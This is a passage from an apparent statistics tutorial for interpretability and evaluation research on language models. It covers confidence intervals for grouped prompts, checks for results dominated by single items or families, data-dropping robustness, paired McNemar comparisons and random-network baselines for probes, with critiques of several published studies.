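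The Bayesian interval is much narrower than the t-interval, partly because of the priors and partly because success rates must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how much they can vary between families. For an overall rate $p$, the variance between family rates is at most $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of an average over four families can't exceed 25 points. The t-interval doesn't incorporate this limit and extends 63 points in either direction.

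The same limit leads to a simple method that needs no prior and no estimate of ρ. The team computes a Wilson interval for the average family rate, with n set to the number of families. For an average rate of 58% across four families, the interval is 20% to 89%. The method assumes the worst case, in which all prompts in a family give the same result, so the interval is wider than necessary when ρ is low. Four families are too few to rule that case out, so the method is a reasonable default for a claim about new families. A team with 20 or more families can use the clustered standard error or the Bayesian model to get a narrower interval.

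### Resampling whole families

To bootstrap a study whose prompts are grouped into families, the researcher resamples whole families with replacement and keeps every prompt in each family drawn. Resampling individual prompts would treat all 24 as independent. Resampling prompts only within their own families would estimate how much the result might vary with new prompts from the same templates.

With few families, there is little to resample. The number of different sets that can result from drawing $F$ families with replacement is

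$$\binom{2F-1}{F},$$

which is 35 for four families, 462 for six and 92,378 for ten. A team can run 10,000 resamples of four families, but it will see the same 35 sets over and over.

For the invented study, this bootstrap gives a percentile interval of 25% to 92%. The interval is too narrow for the same two reasons as with few items. The standard error is 17 points because it lacks the 4/3 correction, and the multiplier is about 1.96 instead of 3.18. If family averages were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval of this kind would contain the true value about 81% of the time with four families and about 87% with six.

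The methods give these intervals for the invented study:

| Method | Claim it suits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, n = 24 | Independently drawn prompts | 39–76% |
| Variation within families only | New prompts from these four templates | 42–75% |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | New templates | 28–85% |
| Family bootstrap | New templates | 25–92% |
| Wilson, n = 4 | New templates | 20–89% |
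| t-interval on four family rates | New templates | −5 to 121% |

All four intervals for new templates include 50%, so the study can't show whether the ablation works on most prompts outside these templates.

Romanou and colleagues use a family bootstrap, with benchmarks as the families. For each model and type of change to the prompt, they report the largest drop in average accuracy and compute its interval by resampling the six benchmarks 10,000 times. For GPT-5, the largest drop from word-level changes such as typos was 9.3 points, with an interval of 4.1 to 17.2.

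Resampling benchmarks was the right choice for a claim about benchmarks in general. Resampling the many questions within each benchmark would have produced a much narrower interval that applied only to these six benchmarks. But six benchmarks give only 462 different resamples, so the "95%" intervals are probably too narrow.

For Llama 3.1-70B on paraphrased questions, the reported drop is −0.01 points, which lies outside its own interval of 0.00 to 0.98. The model's average accuracy rose by about two points under each of the three kinds of paraphrase. The choice of statistic probably caused this mismatch. The reported figure is the largest of several drops, and the bootstrap handles maximums badly. It also seems that the resampled drops were not allowed to be negative, since none of the lower limits in the results is below zero. An interval built this way can't show that paraphrasing helped.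 Reporting the average change for each kind of paraphrase would have avoided the problem.

### Pooled and equal-weight averages

Two averages are common when prompt families differ in size. The pooled rate divides total successes by total prompts, so larger families count for more. The equal-weight average is the mean of the family rates, so every family counts the same. The two are equal in the invented study because every family has six prompts.

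They disagree in Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, which tests whether interpretability methods can correct a language model's mistakes in medical triage. One of the models, Steerling-8B, routes its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts that researchers can adjust. Before any adjustment, the team measured how often the model recognised a hazard in short patient cases written by a physician. An appendix gives the counts for 18 categories of hazard, including these:

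| Hazard | Detected | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription adherence | 2 of 16 | 13% | 3–36% |
| Obstetric emergency | 8 of 13 | 62% | 36–82% |
| Medication reconciliation | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Misuse escalation | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| Paediatric emergency | 7 of 9 | 78% | 45–94% |
| Neurological emergency | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–56% |
| Cardiac emergency | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34–100% |

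Over all 18 categories, the pooled detection rate is 51 of 132, or 39%, and the equal-weight average is 45%. Three categories cause the difference. Cardiac emergencies, suicide risk and overdoses of over-the-counter medicines have two cases each, and the model detected all six. These categories make up 5% of the cases but have a sixth of the weight in the equal-weight average. Without them, the equal-weight average is 34%, below the pooled rate of 36%.

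One changed outcome in a two-case family moves the equal-weight average by 2.8 points, compared with 0.3 points in the family with 16 cases. Small families make this average unstable, so reporting the counts beside it matters even more than it does for a pooled rate.

The totals also don't match the rest of the paper. The category counts add up to 51 detections in 132 cases, but the main results table lists 47 for the same cases. The difference equals the number of hazards the model detected in a separate set of real patient messages, which may be a coincidence. The main table also lists an interval of 26% to 46%, whereas the Wilson formula, the paper's stated method, gives 28% to 44% for 47 of 132. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that the model missed most hazards, but they do affect the intervention results, because the paper reports corrections out of 85 missed hazards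 and the category counts imply 81. Readers can check totals like these only when a paper includes the counts, as Basu and colleagues' does.

Taking the category counts as given, clustering also raises the standard error of the pooled rate, from 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points. For a claim about new kinds of hazard, the 132 cases provide about as much information as 47 independent ones, and a t-interval runs from 24% to 54%. A clinic that cares only about these 18 kinds doesn't need this wider interval, but it should know that the model missed all ten medication-reconciliation cases.

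Neither average answers the clinic's question unless its weights match what the clinic sees. The pooled weights reflect how many cases the physician wrote for each category, and equal weights assume that cardiac emergencies are as common as missed prescriptions. If the shares in the target population are known, the team should use them as weights:

$$\hat p_{\text{target}} = \sum_f w_f\,\hat p_f,$$

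where $w_f$ is the share of family $f$ in the target population. If 70% of the requests a model refuses resemble family D in the invented study, and 10% resemble each of the others, the expected success rate of the ablation is 33% instead of 58%. When the shares are unknown, the team can report the pooled rate, say what determined the family sizes, and publish the counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

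Counts by family can also reveal a problem with the measurement. Basu and colleagues scored a hazard as detected if the model's answer contained a phrase such as "call 911", "emergency room" or "call your doctor". These phrases are more natural in an answer about an obstetric emergency than in one about a privacy breach or a missed prescription, and the model scored 27% on privacy concerns and 13% on prescription adherence. Some of these misses may therefore be due to the scoring rule, although the model also missed all four paediatric overdoses, where such phrases would be natural. They acknowledge that their phrase list may undercount detections. With a refined list, detections across all 144 hazards rose from 51 to 62 for Steerling-8B and from 65 to 105 for Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model they tested.

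## Checking whether one item or family drives the average

Suppose an ablation changes the logit difference on twelve prompts by these amounts:

0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 9.0

The mean is 0.85, but none of the prompts has an effect close to that. Eleven of the effects lie between −0.2 and 0.4 and average 0.11, while the twelfth makes up 88% of the total. A paper that reported "an average effect of 0.85" would be arithmetically correct, but most readers would imagine a moderate effect on most prompts.

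A confidence interval doesn't make it obvious that one item drives the average. The t-interval, −0.78 to 2.48, at least looks suspiciously wide, but the bootstrap percentile interval, about 0.04 to 2.4, is entirely above zero. About 35% of bootstrap resamples omit the 9.0, and their means cluster around 0.11. The others cluster near 0.85, 1.6 or 2.3, depending on whether the resample contains the 9.0 once, twice or three times. A histogram of the resampled means would show these clusters, but the interval's endpoints don't.

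### Four checks

A team can run these checks in a few minutes, in this order:

1. Plot every item as its own dot, coloured by family. Even 200 dots fit in a small figure.
2. State the largest item's share of the total. If all the effects were equal, each share would be 1/n, which is 8% for twelve items.
3. Recompute the result without each item in turn, then without each family.
4. Compare the mean with the median, a trimmed mean and the number of positive effects.

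| Check | Result for the twelve effects |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 |
| Largest item's share of the total | 88% |
| Mean without the largest item | 0.11 |
| Mean without any one of the others | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| Median | 0.1 |
| Mean after trimming one item from each end | 0.14 |
| Positive effects | 9 of 12 |

The share is unreliable when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. The total is then close to zero, so a single item's share can be several hundred per cent. The leave-one-out means don't have this problem.

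A trimmed mean drops a fixed proportion of the items from each end of the sorted values before averaging. In SciPy, `trim_mean(x, 0.1)` drops 10% from each end, rounded down to a whole number of items, so with twelve items it drops one from each end. With 5%, it drops none and returns the ordinary mean, 0.85, so it helps to check how many items the function dropped.

The median describes the typical prompt, while the mean spreads the total effect over all prompts, so a gap between them is not necessarily an error. If an ablation really has an enormous effect on one prompt in twelve, both figures are correct, and the paper needs to say which one its claim is about.

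### How far one item can move an average

If the mean of $n$ items is $\bar x$, their total is $n\bar x$, so the mean without item $i$ is

$$\frac{n\bar x - x_i}{n-1} = \bar x - \frac{x_i-\bar x}{n-1}.$$

Removing an item therefore shifts the mean by the item's distance from the mean, divided by $n-1$. For the 9.0 this is 8.15/11, or 0.74, which takes the mean from 0.85 to 0.11. The whole check takes two lines of code, plus a loop for families:

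```python
import numpy as np

# x: one effect per item; family: an array of labels in the same order
n = len(x)
without_item = (x.sum() - x) / (n - 1)
without_family = {f: x[family != f].mean() for f in np.unique(family)}
```

The shift also has a limit. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so if one item is $d$ above the mean, the others must together be $d$ below it, and this puts a minimum on the standard deviation $s$. The result is

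$$\frac{|x_i-\bar x|}{n-1} \le \frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

so removing one item never moves the mean by more than one standard error. The 9.0 moves it by 0.741, and the standard error is 0.742. This is about as dominant as one item in twelve can be.

If a mean is more than one standard error from zero, removing any single item cannot reverse its sign. A single item can still account for most of the mean's size, and papers usually report the size.

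For a success rate, each item counts as 0 or 1. Removing a failure from a set with $k$ successes in $n$ items raises the rate by $k/[n(n-1)]$. This increase is at most $1/n$, because $k$ is at most $n-1$ when an item has failed. Removing a success also lowers the rate by at most $1/n$. In the invented study, removing one prompt changes the 58% success rate to 57% or 61%.

Dominance by a single item is therefore mainly a problem for numerical averages, but it also matters when the claim is that a behaviour occurs at all. If the behaviour appears on one prompt in 24, removing that prompt lowers the rate by only about four percentage points but leaves no evidence for the claim.

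### Removing a family

A family can dominate a success rate as well as a numerical average, because it contains many items. If a family makes up a share $w$ of the items and has success rate $\hat p_f$, removing it shifts the overall rate $\hat p$ by $w(\hat p-\hat p_f)/(1-w)$. For the invented study, this gives:

| Family removed | Remaining successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 24 | 58% |
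| A | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| B | 9 of 18 | 50% |
| C | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| D | 13 of 18 | 72% |

If one template had been dropped, the abstract could have said that the ablation fails on most prompts or that it works on nearly three-quarters of them, depending on which template was dropped. The range from 44% to 72% is not a confidence interval. It understates the uncertainty about new templates because any two of the five rates share at least half of their prompts.

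The published word-swap results in the Claude study show the same pattern. The overall rate of 40% falls to 24% without the country names and rises to 53% without the numbers.

Removing one family at a time can miss the combined effect of two families that shift the average in the same direction. Families A and B both have high rates, so when the team removes either one, the other keeps the average high. Without both, the rate is 3 of 12, or 25%. Statisticians use the term masking for cases where one outlier hides the influence of another. Four families form only six pairs, so the team can remove each pair in turn.

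### The smallest set that reverses a conclusion

The same idea extends to any number of items, where the goal is to find the smallest set of observations whose removal would change the sign of an estimate, make it non-significant, or produce a significant result in the opposite direction. Trying every set soon becomes impractical. There are over a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, and checking them all at one second per analysis would take more than 33 years.

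Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, propose a shortcut. It has three steps:

1. Give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the estimate changes as each weight changes. This derivative is the observation's influence score. For a mean it is $(x_i-\bar x)/n$.
2. Sort the scores, and add up the largest ones in the relevant direction until the predicted change is big enough to reverse the conclusion.
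3. Remove those observations and rerun the original analysis.

The influence scores are approximate, but the final rerun is exact. A reversal in the rerun therefore confirms that the set reverses the conclusion, although a smaller set may also do so. If the conclusion doesn't reverse, a set that reverses it may still exist, because the approximation can miss it.

Their best-known example is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household, which had an influence score of 4.95, changed the estimate to +0.4 and the standard error to 3.19. Removing 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

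The one-household reversal is less dramatic than it sounds because the original estimate was within one standard error of zero and nobody had claimed a loss. The 15-household result is more worrying because those households make up less than 0.1% of the sample.

Even when the standard error is small, removing a small fraction of the items can change the conclusion. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity depends on the estimate's distance from the threshold where the conclusion changes, divided by a measure of noise. For a mean, that measure is the standard deviation of the items, which doesn't shrink with more data as the standard error does. For example, if a million normally distributed effects have a mean of 0.02 standard deviations, the mean is 20 standard errors above zero, but removing the largest 1% of effects makes it negative.

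In small samples, however, sampling error is usually a more serious threat to the sign of the mean than dominance by a few items. If the mean of 24 effects is significantly different from zero by a t-test, extending the one-item limit to several items shows that at least four must be removed before the sign can change. For roughly normal effects, it takes six or seven. Dominance is usually the more serious threat to the size of the mean.

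A small study doesn't need the approximation either. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, apply the method to gene activity in single cells and say it works best with hundreds of observations or, ideally, thousands. With fewer, they suggest computing the effect of removal exactly. For the twelve effects, the mean without the 9.0 is 0.11, but the estimate from its influence score is 0.17.

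For a plain average, sorting the effects is enough to find the set of any given size whose removal changes the mean most. Removing the largest effects lowers the mean most, and removing the smallest raises it most. Among the twelve prompts, removing just one overturns the claim that the average exceeds 0.5. The claim that the average is positive holds until six are removed, when the remaining six average exactly zero.

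Analyses more complicated than an average need more care. Huang, Burt and colleagues tested several methods on linear regressions, including cases with masking, in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024). Only a simple loop passed every test. It removes the most influential observation, refits the model, recalculates every influence and repeats.

Every dataset has a most influential item, so it helps to know how much influence to expect from chance. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives a formal test for regressions. It estimates how large the maximum influence normally gets by dividing the data into blocks and finding the maximum in each. Two dozen prompts are too few to divide this way, but a rough comparison is possible. The highest of twelve values from a normal distribution is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the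 9.0 is 3.2 standard deviations above it.

### Two votes among 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by fitting a score $\theta_i$ to each model $i$, so that the predicted chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)})$. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the data-dropping method to these scores. They also deleted 1% of the votes at random, 100 times per dataset, and counted how often the top model stayed first.

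| Dataset | Targeted removals that change first place | First place unchanged after random 1% deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 77% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 100% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 100% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 100% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Neither vote was necessarily a mistake. The two versions were nearly tied, so even a small change in the votes could have reversed their order.

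Rankings that allow for sampling error were also sensitive to removing votes. Chatbot Arena publishes a second ranking that places one model above another only if their bootstrap intervals don't overlap. Removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place in that ranking.

MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was the only one of these language-model comparisons whose ranking could not be overturned by removing 1% of its votes. The paper suggests that the questions and judges explain this. That seems plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and a ranking is easier to overturn when the leaders' scores are close.

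### Why random subsets are a weak check

On Vision Arena, removing 28 specific votes is enough to change first place. Deleting a random 1% of the votes, about 298, never changed it, because a random 1% almost never contains those 28.

Salvi and Wolfson (2026), in *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, use random subsets to argue that no particular group of prompts is responsible for their result. They measured hardware activity, not a model's internal representations. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 20 emotional and 20 neutral prompts, eight times each, and recorded when the processor slowed itself down to limit heat or power use. A clustering algorithm then divided the 320 trials into two groups without seeing the labels. Using the trend in slowdowns over each trial, it matched the emotional and neutral labels 60.9% of the time. (With random labels the figure was about 53%, because the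 method always picks the better of the two ways to match groups to labels.)

For the subset check, they drew between 22 and 40 prompts at random, half of them emotional, and repeated this 20 times for each subset size. Mean accuracy stayed between 60.2% and 60.9%. They conclude that the result "is not driven by any particular subset of prompts".

That conclusion doesn't follow from a stable mean. Random subsets of a dataset have the same average as the full dataset, apart from chance, however unequal the items are. If one draws six of the twelve effects above at random, half of the draws include the 9.0 and average 1.59, and the other half average 0.11. Over many draws the mean is 0.85, as it would be for subsets of four or ten, even though these effects are the most lopsided example in this section.

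The spread between draws is more informative. For random subsets of $m$ items out of $n$, the standard deviation of the subset mean is

$$s\sqrt{\frac1m-\frac1n}.$$

Apart from the sample sizes, this depends only on $s$, so it contains the same information as the standard error. It can show that items vary a lot, but not whether one item or many are responsible.

With at least 176 trials per draw, clustering accuracy should behave much like an average, though it isn't exactly one because the algorithm runs again on each subset. Suppose the algorithm classified nine of the 40 prompts correctly every time and did no better than chance on the other 31. Overall accuracy would be 61%, and so would the average over random subsets of any size. Even with 22 prompts per draw, only about one draw in 5,000 would leave out all nine.

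In that scenario, accuracy would vary between the 22-prompt draws with a standard deviation of about three points. Salvi and Wolfson report at most 1.9, so such extreme concentration is unlikely. The spread is therefore better evidence for their claim than the stable mean they rely on. Accuracy for each of the 40 prompts would be better still, because readers could remove the most accurate prompts first and count how many removals bring overall accuracy down to chance.

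Removing one item or one family can't reveal a problem that affects every prompt. The emotional prompts have a more varied vocabulary than the neutral ones, and every subset has the same imbalance. Salvi and Wolfson acknowledge that this could affect the processor's load.

### A smooth average over opposite effects

Leave-one-out checks can also miss opposing effects across items. If an intervention raises the score on many items and lowers it on many others, removing any one item barely changes the average.

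*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note from 2024, describes two cases of misleading averages. One involved steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly with steering strength, but plots of individual questions showed that the probability fell for a substantial fraction of them.

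The smooth curve comes from averaging. Suppose 60% of items gain 1 point for each unit of steering strength and 40% lose 1 point. The average rises in a straight line by 0.2 points per unit, although no item gains 0.2 points per unit. A leave-one-out check on 500 such items would change the slope by less than 0.003, but counting the positive effects would show that only 300 of the 500 items improve.

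The note's other case is a family effect. Researchers found a feature that seemed important when a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It mattered on average over all the prompts, but its activity showed it was involved only when the names came in one of the two orders.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) give the full steering results for 40 datasets and two models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For each item, they fitted a line to the logit difference at seven steering strengths and used its slope to measure how well steering worked. Every dataset included items with negative slopes, and in several datasets nearly half the items did. Some distributions had two separate clusters. The median can then lie between the clusters, where there are almost no items, so a plot of the distribution is more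 useful than any single summary statistic.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Each had two options, labelled A and B, and the researchers had balanced which letter marked the intended answer. Steering still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between items in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

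*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same problem and a partial explanation. The study used seven types of prompt to build steering vectors for 36 datasets. All seven types had a positive average effect, but about a third of the individual samples moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was more reliable when the difference in activity between matching and non-matching answers had a similar direction across training examples. The experiments used one older model, Llama 2 7B, and only multiple-choice questions, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere.

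When Braun and colleagues computed a steering vector from 5 to 30 random training examples, it varied so much between draws that they could not compare prompt types. With 200 or more, the vectors were almost identical. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that vectors generally stabilize with fewer examples on the datasets where steering works best.

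A team that derives a direction from its own 24 prompts should recompute the direction each time it leaves out a prompt. If it recomputes only the average, it will miss any influence the omitted prompt had on the direction.

### When one item or family dominates

The paper should report the result with and without the dominant item. For the twelve effects, one sentence is enough: "The mean effect was 0.85 and the median 0.1; one prompt had an effect of 9.0, and without it the mean was 0.11." The team then needs to find out why that prompt is different.

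An item that drives the average may be an error. The model may split the expected answer into two tokens, so that the logit belongs to the wrong word, or a typo may have made the clean and corrupted prompts differ in more than the intended fact. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) lists contamination and duplicated records among the problems that influential observations can reveal. Another common reason that one item dominates is that its score is a ratio with a tiny denominator. In the earlier activation-patching example, removing the fifth prompt lowers the mean fraction recovered from 180% to 75%.

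If the team finds an error, it should check every item for the same error and rerun the affected ones. Checking only the surprising items would miss errors that happened to produce expected results.

The dominant item may also belong to a real subgroup. The 9.0 could come from the only prompt with a negation, or the only one in French. The team can test this by writing ten new prompts with that property and ten without it, and predicting the result before running them. If the large effect recurs on the ten prompts with the property, the team has a more specific finding than its original one. The twelve original prompts can suggest this explanation but not confirm it, because a single unusual prompt will differ from the others in many ways.

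The team should not delete the item without reporting it. Without the 9.0, the t-interval for the remaining eleven effects is −0.01 to 0.22, which just includes zero. If the team also finds a reason to drop the −0.2, the interval becomes 0.04 to 0.24, and they can claim a significant effect. Each deletion might seem reasonable on its own, but a reader who sees only ten prompts can't tell that the team chose them after looking at the results.

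A trimmed mean drops the same two values openly, by a rule that the team can set in advance. Its standard error has to take the trimming into account:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{trimmed}} = \frac{s_w}{(1-2\gamma)\sqrt n},$$

where $\gamma$ is the proportion trimmed from each end and $s_w$ is the standard deviation after replacing each trimmed value with the nearest one that remains. The multiplier comes from a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of items kept. For the twelve effects, this gives 0.14 with an interval of 0.01 to 0.27, wider than the interval from simply deleting the two values.

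If there is no error and no obvious subgroup, the dominant item stays in the data. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding results that depend on a few observations. They recommend treating such results as less likely to hold in populations that differ somewhat from the one studied. If the prompts were hand-picked, almost any set that someone else wrote would be such a population.

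## Comparing with a control, and choosing the best layer or feature

In the invented study, ablating the chosen direction succeeded on 14 of the 24 prompts (58%) and ablating a random one succeeded on 6 (25%), so the team has to explain a difference of about 33 percentage points. If ablating the random direction had succeeded on 13 prompts, the 58% would have been almost no evidence that the chosen direction matters more than a random one.

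Different controls test different alternative explanations:

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| The unmodified model, run again | The behaviour comes and goes without any intervention |
| A random direction, same layer and same operation | Any disturbance of this layer has the effect |
| A random feature that is about as active | Removing any feature of this size has the effect |
| An untrained model with the same architecture | A probe can read the property from the input text without any training of the model |

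A random direction is often too weak a control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, it carries on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of the activation vector, so ablating it removes almost nothing, while the team's chosen direction may carry far more. A random feature with similar activity is a fairer comparison. In a steering experiment, the random vector should at least have the same length as the steering vector being tested. An untrained model is a good control for a probe, but it is useless for the invented study because it produces gibberish, so there are no refusals to remove.

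### The same prompts under both conditions

Because both ablations ran on the same 24 prompts, the team can cross-tabulate the results:

| | Random direction succeeds | Random direction fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen direction succeeds** | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| **Chosen direction fails** | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | 6 | 18 | 24 |

The two ablations gave different results on ten prompts, and the chosen direction did better on nine of them. If the two directions were equally effective, each would have an even chance of doing better on any of these ten prompts. A split at least as uneven as nine to one, favoring either one, would then have probability 22/1,024, or 0.021. This calculation is McNemar's exact test. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, the test doesn't depend on the prompts where both conditions gave the same result.

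The exact test is conservative when there are few disagreements, for the same reason that the Clopper-Pearson interval is. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives a p-value of 12/1,024, or 0.012.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) follows the traditional advice to use the exact test when there are few disagreements. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against this advice. They calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's false positive rate at the 5% level averaged only 0.9%, compared with 2.1% for the mid-p test. The mid-p rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario, although the test does not guarantee this.

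The choice can matter. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, a lung problem appeared in seven children and disappeared in one. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. Arawjo also recommends mid-p. A team should choose one version in advance rather than pick the smaller p-value afterwards.

The totals alone are not enough to run the test. With 14 and 6 successes on 24 prompts, the two conditions could disagree on as few as 8 prompts or as many as 20. The exact p-value would be 0.008 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. A paper therefore needs to report all four counts, or publish the result for each prompt.

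### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

The Wilson interval is 39% to 76% for the chosen direction and 12% to 45% for the random one. The paired test gives fairly good evidence that the two differ in effectiveness, even though these intervals overlap. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars by eye among common practices that do not establish whether two conditions differ.

Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference. If the estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, their intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.92 times that standard error. A direct test at the 5% level requires a difference of only 2.77 times the standard error, because independent errors partly cancel. Requiring the intervals to be separate therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level.

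The check also doesn't account for the pairing of results by prompt. On some prompts, any disturbance easily removes the behaviour, which raises both rates without affecting the difference. In the invented study, treating the conditions as independent gives a standard error of 13.4 points for the difference, while accounting for the pairing gives 11.3 points. The reduction would be larger if the two conditions gave the same result on more prompts.

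### An interval for the difference

The paired Wald interval for the difference has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. The Bonett-Price interval is a simple repair. As *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) explains, it adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and then applies the Wald formula. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of prompts on which only the first or only the second condition succeeded, the interval is

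$$\tilde d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b+\tilde c-\tilde d^{\,2}}{n+2}}, \qquad \tilde b=\frac{b+1}{n+2},\quad \tilde c=\frac{c+1}{n+2},\quad \tilde d=\tilde b-\tilde c.$$

For the invented study, $b$ is 9, $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 24, so the interval is about 7 to 54 points. The difference to report is still 33 points.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom, binomtest

b, c, n = 9, 1, 24
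exact = binomtest(b, b + c).pvalue
mid_p = exact - binom.pmf(b, b + c, 0.5)     # valid when b and c differ

d = (b - c) / (n + 2)
se = np.sqrt(((b + c + 2) / (n + 2) - d**2) / (n + 2))
interval = d - 1.96 * se, d + 1.96 * se
```

Arawjo's simulations also covered paired yes-or-no data:

| Method | Coverage at n = 15 | Coverage at n = 100 | Worst combination | Real benchmark data, n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
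| Percentile bootstrap | 63% | 89% | 1% | 83% |
| Bonett-Price | 99% | 97% | 92% | 98% |
| May-Johnson, adjusted | 97% | 96% | 80% | 96% |
| Bayesian paired model from Bowyer and colleagues | 99% | 96% | 89% | 97% |

The 63% is an average over scenarios, many of them deliberately lopsided, so the 83% is a better guide to ordinary test sets. The bootstrap fails when disagreements are rare. If two conditions give different results on 8% of items, 29% of 15-item samples contain no disagreements, and the bootstrap interval for those samples has zero width.

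The Bonett-Price interval has 99% coverage, so it is wider than necessary. The adjusted May-Johnson interval is narrower, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case.

For numerical effects, the team can subtract the control's effect from the intervention's on each prompt and compute a t-interval for the average difference.

None of these calculations accounts for prompt families. The chosen direction succeeded on only three prompts in families C and D, so at least six of its nine wins come from A and B. For a claim about new templates, the fair test uses the four family differences. Even if all four favour the chosen direction, a coin-toss test gives a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 on this test requires at least six families.

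### One random direction is one draw

McNemar's test compares the chosen direction with the one random direction that the team drew. It accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not in the draw of the random direction.

To find out whether the chosen direction is unusual, the team has to ablate many random ones. If it ablates $B$ random directions, and $r$ of them succeed on at least as many prompts as the chosen one, then the p-value is

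$$p=\frac{1+r}{B+1}.$$

With a single random direction, the p-value can't be below one half, but with 99 it can be as low as 0.01. Running 99 directions on each of the 24 prompts takes 2,376 runs, which is usually much less work than writing more prompts. This p-value applies only to these 24 prompts, so the team still needs the paired comparison to generalise to others. For that comparison, it can use each prompt's average result over all the random directions as the control.

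### Probes that work on untrained networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, apply the same formula to whole networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The software tested a great many spots, and the researchers had not corrected for this.

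Méloux and colleagues replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers. They then ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged the activity over the tokens of each review. Several principal components (the directions in which the activity varied most) correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on reviews it was not trained on.

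The correlations may partly be flukes like the salmon's, since the test covered many components in many layers, but the probe's accuracy probably isn't a fluke. Even a random network turns different words into different activity, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "terrible" tend to be negative. That pattern would hold on new reviews too, and correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove it. The probe's accuracy shows that the text contained information about sentiment, not that the model had learned anything about it.

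They therefore suggest comparing a trained network with versions of itself that have random weights. They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random versions each:

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None differed significantly from the random versions, although the advantage over them grew in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random versions.
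- **Geography.** A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random versions kept the trained model's word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The trained model's final layers did significantly better.

The sentiment result shows that guessing is a poor baseline for this probe, but it doesn't show that training adds nothing. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer has to beat all of them to be significant at the 0.05 level. A layer that beats 19 of the 20 has a p-value of 0.095. Reaching significance after correcting for BERT's 12 layers would take at least 239 random versions.

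The geography figures also need care, because the paper reports a decrease in fit after the random layers, but its figures show the fit rising from about 0.12 for the word vectors to 0.38.

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that many interpretability questions have no unique answer, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. More prompts make an estimate more precise, but they don't help researchers choose between explanations that also agree on the new prompts. Researchers would have to say in advance which explanations they are considering and which interventions could distinguish them. This seems right, and it means that a narrow interval around an ablation's success rate in a small study doesn't prove that the team has correctly described what the direction represents.

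### The best of 32 layers

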